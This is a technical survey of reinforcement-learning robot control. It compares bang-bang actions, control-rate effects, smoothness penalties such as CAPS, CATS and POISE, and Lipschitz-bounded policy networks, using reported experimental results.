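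The two-valued policies did about as well as the Gaussian ones on most of the simulated tasks, which included walking, running and balancing a pole on a cart. The exceptions were mainly tasks that penalize large actions, SAC on the cart-pole tasks, and DreamerV2 on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger. Even the Gaussian policies mostly chose values near the limits on several tasks without action penalties.

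This left open whether extreme actions were sufficient or just made exploration easier. To find out, Seyde and colleagues trained two student policies to copy an already trained Gaussian policy. One student was also Gaussian, while the other could output only the extremes and learned from the teacher's actions rounded to those values. The students did similarly well on every task except the humanoid, so the teacher's intermediate actions had contributed little on most tasks.

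Seyde and colleagues then degraded the sensor readings by freezing them or setting them to zero for five steps at a time, delaying them by six steps, or adding random noise. In another test, they cut the control rate to between a tenth and a quarter of normal. The two kinds of policy coped about equally well. They suggest this is probably because the robot's own dynamics act as a low-pass filter and smooth out the jumps.

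This is good evidence that bang-bang control need not make a simulated robot worse at its task when sensors fail. The result doesn't extend to hardware, because robustness here meant keeping a high return, which ignores heat and wear. Seyde and colleagues themselves warn that such policies can damage real systems.

They also tried to discourage extremes with two penalties, one on squared actions and one on the change between successive actions. Both had the intended effect on the commands, but the gaits became only slightly more robust, and the four-legged robot did worse on its original reward. On tasks where reward was rare, the penalties could also prevent learning altogether. The Gaussian policies learned to reduce the action penalty by doing less, and ended with a return of zero. The two-valued policies solved the same tasks because all their available actions incurred the same penalty,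 so they couldn't reduce it by doing less.

A follow-up paper, *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024), offers a way around this and shows a limit of the filtering explanation. It starts training with two values per action and adds more as learning goes on, up to nine. With this method, action penalties made the commands noticeably smoother with little loss of the original reward. But on a robot arm whose actions set velocities, two values worked poorly, and the policy performed well only once it had finer choices. This fits the physics, because a 20 Hz ripple of 1 m/s² in an acceleration command moves the arm by about 0.06 millimetres, while a 20 Hz ripple of 1 m/s in a velocity command moves it by 8 millimetres.

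### The task or the training method?

Two-valued policies can still be hard to beat in simulation. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compared methods on eight tasks. On one, a running task, a two-valued version of MPO got the best result, 3.4% ahead of the paper's own method.

Other recent results suggest that the training method often matters as much as the task. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of action values beyond 95% of the limit. When a simulated humanoid had to cross a maze, the share was 0.7% with one training method and 92.3% with another.

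He and colleagues traced part of this to one term in the training objective. Many algorithms give the policy a bonus for entropy, or randomness, so that it keeps exploring. Some implementations compute the bonus before squeezing the action into its permitted range. The policy can then increase the bonus by spreading its samples wider, and nothing in the bonus pulls the mean back from the limits. If the algorithm computes the bonus after squeezing the action, crowding at the limits reduces the bonus and the mean moves inward.

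In the muscle task, with the bonus computed before squeezing, 71% of commands were near a limit and the average return was 13,829. The figures were 30% and 16,011 with no bonus, and 19% and 15,539 with the bonus computed on the sent action. The policy with the most commands near a limit earned the least, so the reward did not require those extremes. The share of commands near a limit followed the same order in a second task, in which a simulated dog had to stand. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the differences in that share are large.

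Pushing a policy harder towards its limits doesn't help even where bang-bang control is right, because the difficult part is knowing when to switch between them. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) tried this on a task that favours bang-bang control and found that ordinary SAC already reached about 97% of full command. In a simplified version of the problem, the added push increased saturation and lowered the return.

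### Testing the reward

The reward formula is the first thing to check. If it has no penalty for acting, nothing discourages needless actions. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trained a policy that earned reward mainly for keeping an aircraft near the centre line of its route. The policy gave an instruction at almost every step, averaging 113 per episode, and often alternated between left and right.

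An engineer can then round every command to the nearest limit in simulation. If the return barely changes, the policy is already bang-bang in practice. To find out whether the reward requires this behavior, the engineer has to retrain with a small squared action penalty and score the new policy on the original reward.

If the original return clearly falls as the extreme actions disappear, those actions were earning reward, and smoother control will reduce performance somewhat. If the return holds, the extreme actions were earning no more reward than smoother ones, and smoothing will sacrifice little performance. If the policy stops moving altogether, the test is inconclusive, because the penalty has probably stopped exploration. The engineer can then start from the trained policy and raise the penalty gradually.

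### A control rate much faster than the machine

Mysore and colleagues found that neural networks seem more prone to jitter when they act much faster than the machine can respond. Real robots often run this way. According to *ACERAC* (2021), common simulated benchmarks use 20 to 60 actions a second, while real robots use 200 to 500 and sometimes 1,000.

The toy problem shows why acting more often can encourage jitter. If the policy acts ten times as often, so that each action moves it only a tenth as far, the two-valued policy alternates around the target with an average error of 0.05 instead of 0.5. At a hundred times the original rate, the error is 0.005. Learning the graded action then brings almost no benefit, but the command still flips across its whole range at every step, a hundred times as often as before.

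*Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) points out that learning also becomes harder as the time between actions shrinks, because the effect of each action becomes negligible and the best one is hard to identify. Some algorithms designed for discrete steps can become unstable at high action rates, according to *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

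It helps to measure the time between actions as a share of the machine's natural period. *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach* (2019) varied this share for a policy that controls the regular vortices behind an obstacle in a flow. At 0.5% of the vortex period, random exploration changed direction too quickly to affect the flow, and the policy learned nothing. At 100%, the policy acted too rarely to control anything, while about 10% worked well. The best share will differ for other machines, but the period is easy to measure.

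An engineer can test whether the control rate is the cause by repeating each action for k steps. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this has the same effect as lowering the rate. On a drone that takes 500 actions a second, k = 4 reduces the rate to 125. The policy needs retraining at the new rate, because holding the old policy's actions makes them 1.5 steps (3 milliseconds) older on average, and that delay can itself cause oscillation.

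Holding each action for several time steps automatically reduces the number of changes, so a better smoothness score alone is weak evidence that the control rate caused the problem. The size of each change is more informative. If the retrained policy still jumps from one limit to the other, only less often, the control rate was not the main cause.

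## Training penalties that make actions smoother

An engineer can make a policy smoother by retraining it with a penalty on roughness. The penalty can go into the reward or into the actor's loss, which is the quantity each training update reduces. Some newer methods change the critic instead of the actor's loss.

### In the reward or in the loss

A reward penalty subtracts a cost for each change of action:

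r'_t = r_t − λ · ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖²

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy should also receive its previous action as an input, because otherwise its reward depends on something it can't observe. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) describes reward penalties as the prevailing approach for walking robots trained in simulation. They require no change to the learning algorithm and can apply to anything the simulator computes, such as joint torque or the force of a footfall.

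The main weakness of a reward penalty is that the policy learns about it only by trial and error, and exploration noise obscures much of the signal. Xie and colleagues draw each action with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the policy's mean. This noise alone makes the squared difference between successive actions 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 on average, while a mean that moves by 0.03 per step adds only 0.0009. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from noise that a smoother mean can't reduce, and an algorithm that adjusts its own noise can lower the penalty by exploring less. Ahn and colleagues also cite reports that reward penalties made oscillation worse on tasks where reward was rare.

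A penalty in the actor's loss uses the mean action, so it contains no exploration noise, and the training software can calculate its exact gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Mysore and colleagues argue that smoothness depends only on the policy's own outputs, so the policy needn't learn it through a learned estimate of the return. But a loss penalty can't cover torque or impact unless the simulator is differentiable. It also treats the recorded states as fixed, so it doesn't teach the policy to avoid situations that require sharp reactions.

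*Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared reward penalties on the first, second and third differences of the actions. It used PPO on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per setting. The third-difference penalty gave the smoothest actions on every task. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the roughness measure fell from 6.8 to 1.4, but the return also fell by 31%, from 1,052 to 725. On the one-legged Hopper, the return fell by 30%, but it varied so much between runs that five are too few to determine the size of the loss. The paper describes the loss of return as modest, which seems to understate it.

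The comparison also favours the third-order penalty, because the roughness measure is computed from the third difference, which this penalty reduces. All three penalties had a weight of 0.1, but for a command that flips between −1 and 1 at every step, the squared first, second and third differences are 4, 16 and 64. The third-order penalty is thus 16 times as strong as the first-order one against this pattern, and a first-order penalty with a larger weight might have done as well.

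### CAPS

Most penalties in the actor's loss descend from CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), the method of Mysore and colleagues. It maximises

J_CAPS = J − λ_T · L_T − λ_S · L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖, with s̄_t drawn from a normal distribution around s_t

J is the algorithm's ordinary objective, and π(s) is the policy's output in state s. L_T and L_S are penalties that encourage temporal and spatial smoothness, respectively. The engineer chooses the size of the perturbation in L_S based on the expected sensor noise.

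Even a perfect policy can incur the temporal penalty. In the toy problem from the previous section, the ideal policy answers an error of 0.3 with an action of 0.3 and then an action of 0, so L_T is 0.3. Suppose instead that the policy always moves by k times the error e, and that training minimises the squared error left after one step plus λ times the squared change of action:

(1 − k)² · e² + λ · k⁴ · e²

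The best k is 0.87 for λ = 0.1 and 0.59 for λ = 1. With the stronger penalty, the policy leaves 41% of the error uncorrected at each step.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks and trained 11 agents for each combination. The average smoothness score improved in all 16 combinations, by a factor of seven in the best case. On the pendulum task, the return fell with three of the four algorithms because smoother policies took longer to reach the goal. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return rose with all four. Both CAPS terms seem to matter, since a simulated drone tracked its commands more accurately with both than with either alone.

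### Which nearby states to compare

A random perturbation mostly misses the direction in which the policy is most sensitive. If only one of 17 inputs affects the command, a random perturbation of a given length typically moves that input by 1/√17, or 24%, of the length. SR2L, which Shen and colleagues published in 2020, uses the worst perturbation within a radius r:

L = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of D(π(s), π(s + δ))

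D measures the difference between two policy outputs. Ahn and colleagues write that SR2L finds δ by repeated gradient ascent within every policy update, which adds computation. Mysore and colleagues note that tests of SR2L showed higher returns and more robustness to noise, but did not measure whether the behaviour was smoother. They expected SR2L to act much like their own spatial term and to need a temporal term as well.

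Xie and colleagues avoid sampling by penalising the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries. For small random perturbations of standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the command is σ² times this sum, so a squared version of the CAPS spatial term would estimate the same quantity from random samples. Calculating the sum exactly made each training iteration about 1.5 times slower with an ordinary network. They therefore designed a network that takes only the motion to be imitated as input and outputs a matrix K and an offset k. The action is K · s + k plus the reference joint angles, where s is the robot's state. The Jacobian with respect to s is then K, so the penalty adds almost no computation. They used a penalty weight of 10 for all their tasks, which ranged from walking to a backflip.

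L2C2, which Kobayashi proposed in 2022, adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the machine's motion. If the machine moved from s to s' in a recorded step, L2C2 compares the output at s with the output at

s̃ = s + ε · (s' − s)

where each input has its own random factor ε between −1 and 1. The penalty smooths the policy over roughly the distance the machine covers in one step and leaves it free to differ beyond that. That distance is a few centimetres for the racing drone at top speed, but almost nothing for a hovering drone. With perfect simulated sensors, the neighbourhood of a nearly motionless machine could be smaller than the noise of its real sensors, and the penalty would then offer little protection.

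In practice, the original L2C2 often did little. With PPO on Hopper, Ahn and colleagues found that it raised the smoothness score from 1.16 to 1.50. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, traced its weakness to three details of the implementation:

- **Weighting.** L2C2 should give more weight to comparison states close to s, but it measures closeness by the largest of the random factors. With 17 inputs, the largest factor averages 17/18, or 0.94, so almost every comparison gets close to the minimum weight. The redesign rescales the distance to raise the average weight.
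- **Saturation.** The original measure of the difference between two action distributions can't exceed 1. Where the distributions barely overlap, the measure is near its ceiling and has almost no gradient, so the penalty is weakest where the policy is roughest. The redesign uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no ceiling.
- **Averaging.** The original takes a plain average over all states in a training batch, so the many smooth states dilute the few rough ones. The redesign gives large penalties extra weight.

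Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesign on three tasks with two algorithms, using 20 training runs each and noisy sensors at test time. It made the actions smoother in all six combinations and raised the return in five. Adding any one of the changes to the original L2C2 brought little improvement.

### Zigzags and steady changes

Like the mean action difference, the CAPS temporal term has the same value for a steady rise in a command as for a zigzag with steps of the same size. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a penalty on the second difference, which is the difference between one change of action and the next. Its method, Grad-CAPS, divides this by the total displacement, a_(t+1) − a_(t−1), so that a policy can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all its changes. Changes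 of +15 and −10 then give 25/5 = 5, and so do changes of +3 and −2, while changes of +15 and +10 give 5/25 = 0.2.

The version that Lee and colleagues trained with loses much of this effect. They multiply by tanh(1/displacement) instead of dividing by the displacement, which keeps the penalty from exploding when the displacement is near zero. For a single action between −1 and 1, the displacement is at most 2, so this factor lies between 0.46 and 1. It can therefore change the relative penalty by at most a factor of about two, whereas the original division could change it by any amount.

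Grad-CAPS preserved return well. On Half-Cheetah with SAC, the return was 13,060 without a penalty, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. But Grad-CAPS reduced the average action change by only 10% on that task, while CAPS reduced it by 39%. Grad-CAPS did better on a simulated humanoid, where the average change fell by 34% and the return rose by 6%.

ASAP combines a second-difference penalty with a new definition of nearby states. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) object that the perturbed states in CAPS and L2C2 are artificial and may never be reached by the machine. ASAP instead treats two states as similar if the machine could reach both from the same preceding state. A recorded step contains only one of the possible successors, so ASAP adds a second output to the actor that predicts the next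 action from the preceding state. With training, the prediction approximates the average action over the possible successors, and a penalty pulls the actual action towards it.

The neighbourhood therefore depends on randomness in training. In a simulator without noise, each state would have only one successor under a policy that doesn't explore. The prediction could then match the action perfectly, and the spatial penalty would be zero however sensitive the policy was.

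Across six tasks, ASAP reduced the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC. Kwak and Hwang also kept the second-difference penalty fixed on Hopper and Walker, a two-legged robot, and varied only the spatial term. The ASAP term reduced the score by a further 30.9%, the CAPS term by 15.1% and the L2C2 term by 4.9%. But with TD3, which trains a policy without built-in randomness, both *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* and *POISE* found that ASAP made actions on the lunar lander and pendulum tasks rougher than training without a penalty did.

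### CATS and the spatial effect of a temporal penalty

Ahn and colleagues dropped the spatial term, so CATS penalises only the squared difference between the policy's outputs in successive states. They prove that this temporal penalty also limits some of the differences between outputs in states that don't follow one another, so the policy may be less sensitive to noise in other directions than one would expect.

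Let μ(s) be the policy's mean action in state s, and let s' be the state that follows s. The temporal penalty is

L_T = average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s')‖²

Now pick a next state s', and draw two states u and v independently from those that lead to it, in proportion to how often each does so. Define

L_S = average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖²

The claim is that L_S ≤ 2 · L_T. The proof has four steps:

1. Group the recorded steps by their next state. For each s', the temporal penalty is the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(s')‖² over the states u that lead to it.
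2. Let m be the average of μ(u) over those states. Then the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(s')‖² equals the average of ‖μ(u) − m‖² plus ‖m − μ(s')‖². The cross term vanishes because μ(u) − m averages to zero.
3. For two independent draws, the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² is twice the average of ‖μ(u) − m‖², just as the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances.
4. Averaging over all next states gives L_T = L_S/2 + average of ‖m − μ(s')‖². The last term can't be negative, so L_S is at most 2 · L_T.

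Suppose two equally common states lead to the same next state s', with actions of 0.2 and 0.6, and the action in s' is 0.5. Then L_T is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. Two states drawn independently have different actions half the time, and those actions differ by 0.4, so L_S is 0.16/2 = 0.08, below the limit of 0.10.

The result doesn't prove that the policy is spatially smooth. It covers only states that share a next state, which may be far apart, and it leaves out nearby states that don't share one. If each next state has only one possible predecessor, u and v are always the same state, L_S is zero, and the inequality gives no information about sensitivity. The result also holds only on average over visited states, so it allows a few large jumps and places no limit on states the machine never visited.

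Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the gap and hypothesize that nearby states often share possible next states. Their measurements mostly support this. When they added noise to the inputs, CATS policies were about as insensitive to it as policies from several explicitly spatial methods, except with SAC on the lunar lander. But the spatial term in CAPS can help when noise is heavy. With PPO on Walker, CATS scored better on smoothness without noise (0.41 against 0.51), while CAPS scored better at the highest noise level (0.96 against 1.12).

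### Raising the penalty during training

A strong penalty from the first update can prevent the policy from finding good behaviour at all. CATS therefore starts at zero and raises the weight in a straight line:

weight after k of K training steps = (k / K) · λ

Ahn and colleagues compared this ramp with two constant weights, λ and λ/2, on three tasks with PPO and SAC. The ramp gave the highest return in five of the six combinations. The clearest case was Ant with SAC, where the return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full weight throughout and 4,251 with the ramp. However, the full weight produced smoother actions there, with a score of 0.29 against 0.56 for the ramp (lower is smoother).

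In the main test, CATS reduced the smoothness score by an average of 63.2% across five tasks with PPO and SAC, with ten training runs for each combination. The reduction ranged from 7% for PPO on the lunar lander to 91% for PPO on Ant. The average return was at least as high as without a penalty in all ten combinations. Training took 19.8% longer with CATS and 28.6% to 83.5% longer with the other smoothing methods.

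The margin over those other methods is less certain because Ahn and colleagues tuned the settings of CATS and LipsNet++, a network design with limited sensitivity, but ran CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP with the settings from the ASAP experiments. A separate test addressed this problem by comparing policies at matched levels of smoothness. Temporal and spatial penalties gave similar returns at moderate levels, but the temporal penalty preserved much more of the return at strong levels.

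### When the critic is nearly flat

All the actor penalties described so far work against the critic when its estimates favour very different actions in neighbouring states. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field* argues that these penalties treat a symptom, and that the cause is the shape of the critic.

Let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s, and let a*(s) be the action with the highest estimate. At a peak inside the permitted range, the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero:

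∂Q/∂a = 0 at a = a*(s)

This remains true as the state changes, so the total derivative of the slope with respect to s is also zero:

∂²Q/∂s∂a + (∂²Q/∂a²) · da*/ds = 0

Solving for the sensitivity of the best action gives

da*/ds = −(∂²Q/∂s∂a) / (∂²Q/∂a²)

The sensitivity of the best action to the state is, in size, the rate at which the slope changes with the state divided by the curvature of the peak. If that rate never exceeds M in size and the curvature is always at least μ in size, the best action moves by at most M/μ per unit change of state. With several actions, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix.

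For a state s and action a, the function Q = s · a − (B/2) · a² peaks at a* = s/B, where B sets the curvature. If B is 1, a change of 0.01 in the state moves the best action by 0.01. If B is 0.05, the peak is nearly flat, and the same change moves the best action by 0.2. The squared action cost in the previous section also made commands less extreme by adding curvature.

*POISE* calculates how much the critic's estimate falls if the policy keeps its old action after the state has changed. If u is the change in slope caused by the new state, and B is now the size of the curvature, the loss is approximately

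u² / (2B)

In the flat example, u is 0.01 and the loss is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. An actor that follows this critic changes its command by a tenth of the full range to gain 0.001. With B = 1, a shift that large would be worth 0.02. Removing jitter when the critic is flat therefore often loses little value, at least if the critic's estimates are right.

Both formulas require the critic to have a curved peak inside the permitted range of actions. In the tests of *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field*, ordinary TD3 critics had the required curvature at only 14% to 47% of visited states on five of six tasks. The formulas also fail for actions at a limit. The paper says actions rarely reach a limit in practice, but the muscle-driven policy in the previous section sent most of its commands near one.

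### PAVE and POISE

PAVE, the method from *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field*, adds three penalties to the critic's loss and leaves the actor's loss unchanged. The first two are meant to reduce M by limiting how much the slope ∂Q/∂a changes, one under a random perturbation of the state and the other between successive states. The third applies wherever the critic is too flat or curves upwards, and is meant to keep μ away from zero. With all three, the share of states with the required curvature rose to between 64% and 100%.

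The curvature penalty matters because training could easily satisfy the two slope penalties by flattening the critic. On Walker with TD3, the slope penalties lowered the smoothness score from 1.99 to 1.50, but the return fell slightly, from 4,834 to 4,648. Adding the curvature penalty lowered the score to 1.27 and raised the return to 5,563.

POISE replaces these separate terms with a single penalty based on u²/B, so a change in slope counts for more where the critic is flat. Real critics often curve the wrong way, so POISE uses the absolute value of the curvature, with a set minimum. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the critic more curved, since policies were about as rough as with no penalty when POISE blocked the penalty from changing the curvature.

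With TD3 on six tasks and five training runs per task, POISE reduced the smoothness score by an average factor of 5.9, and PAVE by 2.2. A factor of 14 on the lunar lander raises the POISE average; the geometric mean is 4.5. The return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper.

The drop in return on Hopper depends on tuning. *POISE* chose the penalty weight for each task using the test runs, which biases the result in the penalty's favour. With one weight for all tasks, chosen on separate runs, the smoothness score on Hopper improved further, but the return was 26% below that of the unpenalised policy. Five runs is also a small sample for this task. PAVE raised the Hopper return by 8% in its own paper but lowered it by 21% when *POISE* retrained it.

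POISE policies also lost less of their return than the other policies when the control loop was slow. When each action lasted four steps, they lost 42% on Hopper and 34% on Walker, while all the other policies lost at least 81%.

*POISE* did not include CATS in its comparison, but both methods have results for SAC on the same five tasks. Each score column gives the value without the method, then with it.

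| Task (SAC) | CATS: score | CATS: return | POISE: score | POISE: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.29 → 0.56 | +16% | 1.99 → 0.64 | −6% |
| Hopper | 1.51 → 0.26 | +15% | 0.78 → 0.18 | −15% |
| Lunar lander | 0.42 → 0.20 | +1% | 0.32 → 0.22 | +1% |
| Pendulum | 0.98 → 0.29 | 0% | 0.51 → 0.29 | −2% |
| Walker | 1.27 → 0.42 | +13% | 0.71 → 0.33 | −7% |

CATS shows the larger reduction on every task, but its unpenalised policies were rougher, and the final scores are close. CATS is probably the better first choice, since it has only one weight to set and works with PPO. PAVE and POISE need a critic that scores individual actions, and the standard PPO critic scores only states.

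### Signs of a badly set penalty

The clearest sign that a penalty is too strong is a better smoothness score with a lower return on the original reward, as with CAPS on Half-Cheetah. A penalty can also remove the sharp changes that a task needs without making the actions much smoother overall. Lee and colleagues trained policies to follow a square wave, which consists of sudden jumps. CAPS lowered the return from −14.3 to −18.6 but reduced the average action change only from 0.15 to 0.14.

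A smoothness penalty can make results vary more between training runs, which is easy to miss when the average return barely changes. When Kwak and Hwang trained a simulated robot arm to lift a cube, the ASAP penalty lowered the average return only from 136 to 134, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 15 to 32. They attribute the wider spread to the penalty restricting exploration, so that some runs never learned the task properly. An engineer who sees this can start the penalty later or raise it gradually.

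If changing the penalty's weight barely changes the smoothness score, the penalty itself may be faulty. Kobayashi and Yamanaka varied the weight of the original L2C2 on Ant and saw only a slight effect at any setting, because the penalty had almost no gradient where the policy was roughest. Logging the size of the penalty's gradient next to that of the ordinary loss would make this problem visible sooner than more tuning would.

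A penalty that is too weak may also do harm late in training. On a four-legged robot, a simplified L2C2 gave slightly smoother walking after 8,000 training iterations, but its results were worse on nearly every measure after 20,000. The unpenalised policy and the redesigned L2C2 generally improved over the same period. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suspect that the weak penalty destabilised training.

A policy that is smooth with clean readings but rough with realistic noise needs more spatial smoothing, which a spatial penalty term provides directly. With SAC on Hopper, for example, the CATS score rose from 0.26 without noise to 1.43 at the highest noise level. Ahn and colleagues also tried adding noise to the next state inside the temporal penalty. This made the lunar lander and pendulum policies less sensitive but lowered their return.

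## Limiting the policy's sensitivity with a Lipschitz bound

The penalties in the previous section make a policy smoother on average, over the states that appear in training. They don't limit its reaction to a reading that training never produced. A Lipschitz bound does. If a policy π has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, then for any observation o and any error n of size at most e,

‖π(o + n) − π(o)‖ ≤ K · e

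With K = 4 and e = 0.01, the error moves the action by at most 0.04. The error can reverse direction between steps, so it can increase the change between successive actions by up to 0.08.

### What the guarantee covers

The size e is the length of the whole error vector. If each of 17 inputs is off by 0.01, that length is √17 × 0.01, or about 0.041.

Input scaling changes K as well. Training software often divides each input by its typical spread before the network receives it, and the bound then applies to the rescaled inputs. Suppose an angle typically varies by 0.02 radians and the network has a bound of 4. An angle error of 0.01 radians reaches the network as 0.5, so the action could move by up to 4 × 0.5 = 2, the entire range from −1 to 1. Measured in radians, the same policy has a bound of 4 / 0.02 = 200. An engineer must therefore convert the expected sensor errors into the network's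 units before multiplying by K.

The controller's Lipschitz bound also depends on any processing between the network and the motors. Clipping the command never increases its sensitivity, but an amplifier with a gain of 5 multiplies the bound by 5. *APECS* (2025), which describes a controller that takes human input, points out that when there are nonlinear mappings around a network, the whole controller's Lipschitz constant may not change in proportion to the network's.

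A low constant also doesn't make the action correct. If every command from a policy that balances a pendulum is reversed in sign, the constant stays the same, but the policy now pushes the pendulum away from upright. A policy that always sends full power has a constant of zero. The bound only keeps the action within K · e of what the policy would have done with a perfect reading, and that action may itself have been wrong.

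A small change in action can still cause a large loss of performance. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much return a policy trained to copy demonstrations can lose when its input errors are bounded. The theorem assumes that the machine's dynamics and the reward are also Lipschitz, which is doubtful when a robot's foot hits the ground.

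### Multiplying the layers

A standard policy network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector. The network then applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero.

The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The constant vector that each layer adds shifts all outputs equally, so it doesn't change the differences between them. Common activation functions have slopes of at most 1, so they never enlarge a difference. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

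If two layers have norms 3 and 4, two inputs a distance of 1 apart are at most 3 apart after the first layer. The activation can't increase this distance, so they are at most 4 × 3 = 12 apart after the second.

The true constant may be far lower than the bound, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one component by 3 and the other by 0.5, while the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 4. The norms are still 3 and 4, so the bound is 12, but the two layers together multiply the components by at most 1.5 and 2. The true constant is therefore 2.

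The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute because it depends on which ReLUs can be active together, and a layer with 64 of them has about 2 × 10¹⁹ on-off patterns. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers can instead search for the pair of inputs with the highest ratio of output change to input change, but this gives a lower bound on the constant, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

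A Lipschitz bound for the neighbourhood of one state is often much tighter than one for all inputs, according to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025). The local bound may be more useful if the engineer can show that the machine stays within a known operating range.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation enforces the product bound by dividing each matrix by its own spectral norm. Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, also multiply by a chosen constant δ:

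Ŵ = δ · W / ‖W‖

Each layer then has norm δ. Four layers with δ = 1.5 give a bound of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

Computing the exact norm at every training update would be slow. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) describes the usual approximation, which keeps two vectors u and v close to the directions of greatest stretch. A standard way to update them is power iteration:

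1. Multiply v by W and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new u.
2. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale again. This is the new v.
3. Estimate the norm as u · (Wv).

For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and the other by 1, starting with v halfway between them, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The estimate approaches the true norm of 3 from below, so dividing the weights by it can leave the layer slightly above its limit. An engineer who wants a certificate should compute the exact norms once after training, which takes very little time for a small policy network.

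*The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) objects that limiting every layer is stricter than limiting the product, since a small layer could offset a large one. This matters less than it seems with ReLU, because dividing one layer by 3 and multiplying the next by 3 leaves the function unchanged, so a network within the product limit can usually be rewritten to satisfy the layer limits too. It matters more with tanh. For example, 0.1 · tanh(10x) is never steeper than 1, but it needs a weight of 10 inside the tanh.

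Normalising only some of the layers doesn't bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Christmann and colleagues tested a variant that normalises only the output layer, which leaves the norms of the earlier layers unbounded. This variant produced the very smooth policy that barely learned to turn a cube.

### Layers with the bound built in

Other designs compute their weights from parameters that training can change freely, using a formula that guarantees the bound. Barbara, Wang and Manchester compared three of these designs against spectral normalisation in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*.

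**AOL layers** rescale each column of a freely chosen matrix so that its spectral norm can't exceed 1. Training tends to bring all the singular values close to 1, so the signal shrinks less from layer to layer than with spectral normalisation.

**Cayley layers** stretch and shrink nothing. The formula takes any square matrix P, forms A = P − Pᵀ, and computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The result is always orthogonal, which means that it preserves every length. For a 2 × 2 matrix it is a rotation.

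**Sandwich layers** limit the whole layer, including its activation function σ, and leave the individual matrices freer:

g(x) = √2 · Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹ B x + b)

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. With a single unit, all three are ordinary numbers. Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel in the slope, so its size is at most 2|AB|, which can't exceed A² + B² = 1. If Ψ is 0.1 and A and B are equal, the layer computes 0.1 · tanh(10x + b), the kind of function that spectral normalisation rules out.

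Barbara and colleagues multiply both the input and the output of a stack of these layers by √γ to get a Lipschitz bound of γ. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) had used a related design for robots, scaling the output of a network whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 to get the desired constant.

### The pendulum and Pong

Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing up a pendulum with a motor torque limited to ±1 newton-metre. Without disturbances, a Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned a reward of −157, almost as good as an unconstrained policy's −153. When they delayed the readings by two samples, or 0.1 seconds, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright.

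They also tested adversarial noise, which consists of reading errors chosen by an attacker to do the most damage. With errors of size 0.11, the unconstrained policy again failed, while the bounded policy kept the pendulum upright with minor oscillations. Its bound of 4 partly explains this, because an error of that size could change the torque by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton-metres. Across ten training runs per setting, results improved steadily as the bound became tighter, until a bound of 3 damaged ordinary performance.

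The second task was the video game Pong, where the policy sees the screen and moves a paddle. A perfect score is 21. Because the paddle moves are discrete, the game tests resistance to noise but not jitter. The table gives averages over four training runs, and the last two columns show how much noise made the policy lose. Those two columns use different measures of noise size, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

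| Layers | Certified bound | Highest sensitivity found | Score without noise | Random noise to beat it | Adversarial noise to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
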